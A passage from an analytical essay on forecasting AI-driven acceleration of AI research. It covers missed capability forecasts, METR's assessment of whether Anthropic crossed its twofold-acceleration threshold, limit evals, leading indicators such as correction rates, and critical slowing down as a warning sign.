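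The next miss was an underestimate. In January 2026 Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. In March she explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) why this already looked much too low. METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By November the horizon was about 40 hours, well above her median but at the edge of her January range.

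The AI Futures Project's forecasts were further off. It publishes separate forecasts for several team members, who put their own assumptions into a shared model. In August 2026, even the most aggressive forecast, Daniel Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues inferred a factor of 1.7 from METR's assessment of Anthropic. That put progress about five months ahead of the group's *AI 2027* scenario, which many readers had considered extreme.

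The group then moved its dates. Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that the superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. By 10 November, all the forecasters on the team expected it in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development much. They also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. They compared several methods:

| Method | Date for the superhuman AI researcher |
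|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the old model that match a factor of 1.7 in November | February 2027 |

Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the miss in the model's inputs and structure but reached no firm conclusion. They inferred that each point on the capability index had recently been adding more to research productivity than earlier points had. This fits Davidson's view that a moderate rise in capability brought a large increase in useful labour. It also fits the break-even rule, since a small gain in success can make many jobs worth handing over at about the same time. A model that assumes a steady return per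 point would fail to predict such a change.

The new dates could be an overcorrection. The methods agree fairly well, but they rely heavily on data from one company, and the group said METR's report was its biggest single reason for changing its mind. The last method also shows how much one observation can mislead. When Lifland and colleagues required the model to match a factor of 1.2 in May as well as 1.7 in November, the model's dates moved later, because many of the runs that matched November alone grew too fast.

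METR also said that an overall speedup of 1.3 times would not surprise it. If AI caused 80% of that increase, it would account for a speedup of 1.24 times, within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had expected for the year, as Mowshowitz reports.

How far to move depends on how much one trusted the old model and how much one trusts the new measurement. Suppose METR had a 60% chance of reporting a doubling if the true factor was at least 1.7, and a 10% chance if it was lower. Someone who fully trusted the old model would go from 4% to

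$$\frac{0.04\times0.6}{0.04\times0.6+0.96\times0.1} = 20\%$$

Someone who doubted the model enough to start at 22% would end at 63%. Both people would be right to change their forecasts a great deal, but only the second should now think the higher factor is likely. Lifland and colleagues published five days after METR and acknowledged that their modelling might contain errors.

### Judging whether a company has crossed its own threshold

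A claim of twofold acceleration is hard to judge even with inside information, as Anthropic's threshold shows. Progress must be twice as fast as the company's best sustained pace before AI helped much, and AI must be a plausible cause. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that the pace must also be twice what the company would expect without significant help from AI, and that the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration. A doubling the company expects counts as much as one it has observed. A company can also meet the threshold with a single model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

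In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of large acceleration before full automation and had counted a missing survey response as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. It asked Anthropic to publish more leading indicators.

Anthropic wrote in its public risk report for August that AI had sped up its research significantly, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that an unpublished version of the report was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor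 of 1.97, and argued that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

METR was right about the wording. If an estimate of 1.97 has a standard error of 0.3, there is a 46% chance that the true value is above 2. But the estimate alone didn't show that Anthropic had crossed the threshold either. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed it by 15 July. The choice of baseline could also change the conclusion. Brinsa says Anthropic had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which may make the later increase look larger. If the company's fastest sustained pace was 20% above the average that an analyst used as the baseline, using that pace instead would reduce a factor of 1.97 to 1.64.

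The company's position changed quickly that autumn, in documents for its planned share sale:

- **26 October:** Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- **2 November:** It added that this had already happened to it in the past.
- **9 November:** In its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, it said that it did not consider this model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain.
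- **10 November:** It told investors that it had met the threshold, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

The last two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's path. METR (2026) likewise thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

A company can cross such a threshold months before it can show that it has. Suppose its capability index has been rising by 14 points a year and the pace suddenly doubles. After *m* months, new models score 14*m*/12 points above the old trend. If each model's score is uncertain by four points, the first model clearly above the trend appears after about three and a half months. If research also takes three months to reach a finished model, the company learns of the change more than six months after it happened. By then it has made more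 progress than it used to make in a year.

The policy reduces this delay by allowing Anthropic to act on what it expects. It also makes the decision harder to check, because the company redacted the forecasts for future models from METR's assessment. Zinner points out that Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

Capability tests may not settle the question either, because they tend to run out of hard enough tasks near the threshold. When METR tested Mythos Preview, only five of the 228 tasks it was using were 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks, partly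 because it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended task.

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed preparing for this with "limit evals", the hardest tests that are practical to run for a given capability. If a model fails an easier test that it would have to pass first, it probably lacks the capability. If it passes the limit eval, no harder practical test remains, and a company should assume that the model may have the capability. A suitable limit eval for an AI principal investigator would be a blind comparison of AI-led and human-led projects. Such a test takes months, so a laboratory has to start it well before it expects AI to pass.

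### Signs that move early

Leading indicators are useful if they change before the shift does, but each can also change for other reasons.

One possible early sign is a fall in how often people correct or overrule AI, which should come before a laboratory stops checking its work. But people give better AI harder work, which can push the overall correction rate up even as AI improves at everything. Suppose AI needs correction on 10% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, and 90% of tasks are easy. The overall rate is 15%. A year later, the rates are 5% and 40%, but half of the tasks are now hard, so the overall rate has risen to 22.5%. A forecaster should therefore track the rate on a fixed kind of task.

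The correction rate can also fall because reviewers have stopped paying attention. A laboratory can test for this by planting errors in some of the work. If reviewers correct 3% of AI's decisions but catch only 60% of planted errors, the true error rate is about 5%.

The share of work that has reached the automation level just below the target should also rise early. At Anthropic, more than 90% of the measured work had reached AL3 by August 2026, and 26% had reached AL4. If tasks follow a bell curve, the thresholds for these levels are about 1.9 standard deviations apart. If the threshold for AL5 is equally far above the one for AL4, and AI keeps improving at its recent rate of 1.7 standard deviations every six months, AI would do half of the tasks alone by about May 2027 and 90% by about October. Mowshowitz cites a similar extrapolation by Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research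 by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to automating all of it by the end of the year.

However, the spacing between the levels is a guess. If AL5 is twice as far away as assumed, AI would reach the halfway mark around December 2027 instead of May. No task in the index had reached AL5 by August, so the data can't show how far away it is. A large share of tasks may also stay at AL4 for years if reaching AL5 depends on a different skill or on who is responsible for mistakes.

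To track AI's role in a principal investigator's work, a laboratory could record how often its scientists adopt research questions that AI proposed. That rate might rise simply because AI has learned to suggest safe variations on current projects. The laboratory would learn more by following the adopted questions for a year and comparing their results with those of questions that people proposed.

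The most useful date for dating a shift inside an AI company is often the day most employees get access to a new model, which can be long before its release. METR used these dates to place unreleased models on Anthropic's trend. The dates show when a model could have begun to affect research, but not whether it did, and companies rarely publish them.

### Critical slowing down

Ecologists have a warning sign that doesn't depend on knowing where a tipping point lies. After a disturbance such as a storm, a healthy lake returns to its usual state. As the lake approaches a tipping point, the forces that restore it weaken and it recovers more slowly, which ecologists call critical slowing down. In the simplest model, *x* is the distance from the usual state and λ is the recovery rate:

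$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\lambda x + \text{random disturbances}$$

The variance of *x* is proportional to 1/λ, and the correlation between readings taken a time Δ*t* apart is *e*^(−λΔ*t*). If λ falls from 1 to 0.1 per week, the lake takes ten times as long to recover. Its variance rises tenfold, and the correlation between one week's reading and the next rises from 0.37 to 0.90. Researchers can therefore look for rising variance and correlation in ordinary measurements.

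None of this happens when a laboratory simply chooses whichever method takes less time. In the one-hour job with 20 minutes of instructing and checking, AI becomes worthwhile at a success rate of one third. A scientist who tries AI when it succeeds 20% of the time loses 8 minutes on average and goes back to working by hand. At 32%, the scientist loses less than a minute on average but goes back just as quickly. No restoring force weakens as the threshold approaches, so the laboratory's habits would give no warning. The laboratory could see the threshold approaching by running occasional trials and measuring how the average loss shrinks.

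Critical slowing down can occur when people's choices depend on one another. In the earlier example of laboratories whose thresholds follow a bell curve, suppose a temporary grant persuades a few extra laboratories to use AI. After one round of decisions, about 10% of that increase remains if the average threshold is 50%, 37% if it is 40%, and 76% if it is 36%, just before nearly every laboratory adopts AI. If AI use lasts longer and longer after temporary trials end, the field may be close to tipping.

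This would be hard to detect, because quarterly surveys give only 20 readings in five years, and better AI would keep lowering the thresholds during that time. The method is even less suited to AI progress itself, because capability keeps growing and so has no usual state to return to.
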